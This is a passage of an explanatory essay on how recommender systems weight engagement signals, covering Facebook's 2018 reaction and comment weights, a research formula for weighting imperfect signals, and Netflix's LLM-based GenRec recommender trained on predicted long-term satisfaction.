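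Some press coverage, such as The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, focused on the "angry" reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that all five new reactions, including "love", had the same weight. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so indicates a stronger emotional response. A staff member warned early on that the change could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

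The points for comments had the same weakness on a larger scale. A count of comments doesn't distinguish a quarrel from a friendly conversation. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

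Hagey and Horwitz report that the change succeeded by Facebook's own measures. In tests that August, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

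Publishers and politicians adapted to the new points. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. These complaints came from organisations that depended on Facebook for their audience, but the company's data scientists took them seriously and proposed remedies.

One remedy was to remove the boost for posts that the system expected people to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. Zuckerberg resisted extending it to other topics. According to an internal memo, he was open to testing, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure, which Facebook had originally introduced to improve the feed.

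In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. He added that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company has a team to limit the damage. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some had been growing for decades. His reply to the broadest accusation is fair, but it doesn't explain why users rated their feeds as worse.

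### Choosing weights for imperfect signals

If no signal is perfect, a company has to decide how much to trust each one. Milli, Pierson and Garg offer a formula. They call a signal value-faithful if people are more likely to give it to an item they value than to one they don't. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people click on both good and bad items. Signals also differ in how accurately a system can predict them. In a model with two items, the weights most likely to put the better one first are proportional to

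weight = value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error.

Suppose a better item raises the predicted survey score by 0.6 and the predicted like score by 0.4, with error variances of 1.2 and 0.1. The formula gives surveys a weight of 0.5 and likes a weight of 4, even though surveys are more faithful. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these weights rank the better item first 84% of the time, compared with 71% for weights based on faithfulness alone.

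The third property is how hard a signal is to game. In the model, producers can pay to raise any signal without changing the item, for example with a misleading title. Both producers face the same costs and end up making the same effort, so gaming wastes their money without changing the ranking or the weights that are best for users. Producers are better off if the platform favours signals that are hard to game.

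This result wouldn't carry over to Facebook in 2018, where parties and publishers changed what they posted. Milli, Pierson and Garg note that the result fails when effort makes items better, and it also fails when effort makes them worse. If a signal rewards hostility, users still see the additional hostile posts even when every party produces them equally.

The researchers tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million. They treated the "love" reaction as a sign of true value and judged the other five reactions by their correlation with it. Each month they computed new weights and used them to rank the following month's most-viewed links. These weights produced more total value than either Facebook's weights or weights that ignored prediction errors.

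That comparison depends on "love" being a good measure, since the researchers used it both to choose the weights and to judge the results. Two independent checks are more convincing. The links that ranked highest under their weights contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites with better expert ratings. The test used past data, so it does not show how people would have reacted to the new ranking.

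### Rewards for later satisfaction at Netflix

Netflix tries to measure quality by what people do afterwards. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that the company built on a large language model. It takes a text description of what a member has watched and scores every title in the catalogue. It is trained to predict what members went on to watch or rate highly, with some examples weighted more than others.

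Separate reward models set the weights. They give higher values to actions that past data link to members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged over time. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is then

loss = weight × (−log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the title the member chose. If one film has a weight of 2 and another has a weight of 0.5, the first has four times the influence. Other rewards adjust the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts to suit business goals, so the weights don't measure satisfaction alone.

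Li and colleagues use these predictions because the real long-term outcomes are noisy and arrive late. They also tried reinforcement learning, which gave further gains in early experiments but cost too much to train. GenRec largely avoids the browsing trap described earlier because it ranks titles for one request at a time. An agent that planned many steps ahead could count the same future benefit twice, once in the reward and again when the member returned.

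In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec improved the company's core metric by 0.006% compared with a system that engineers had refined for years. Netflix considers this gain meaningful at its scale and reports statistically significant gains on short-term and long-term measures. GenRec also needed about one-fortieth as many labelled examples in its final stage of training.

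The test compared two entire systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding later satisfaction. Li and colleagues don't say what the core metric is. Four weeks is also short, given that Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra advertising.

An action that predicts later return may not cause it either. Suppose 90% of members who finish a documentary are still subscribers a month later, compared with 80% of other members. Documentaries may have persuaded some of them to stay, or long-standing members may watch more documentaries. In the second case, recommending documentaries to everyone would not keep anyone longer. To tell these apart, Netflix could recommend documentaries to a random group of members and see whether they stayed at a higher rate than the rest.

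Even a proven effect on retention would not show that people are satisfied. They may keep a subscription out of habit, or because someone else in the household uses it. Retention is also closely tied to revenue for a subscription service, so a company that uses it to measure quality may end up with a second measure of revenue instead.
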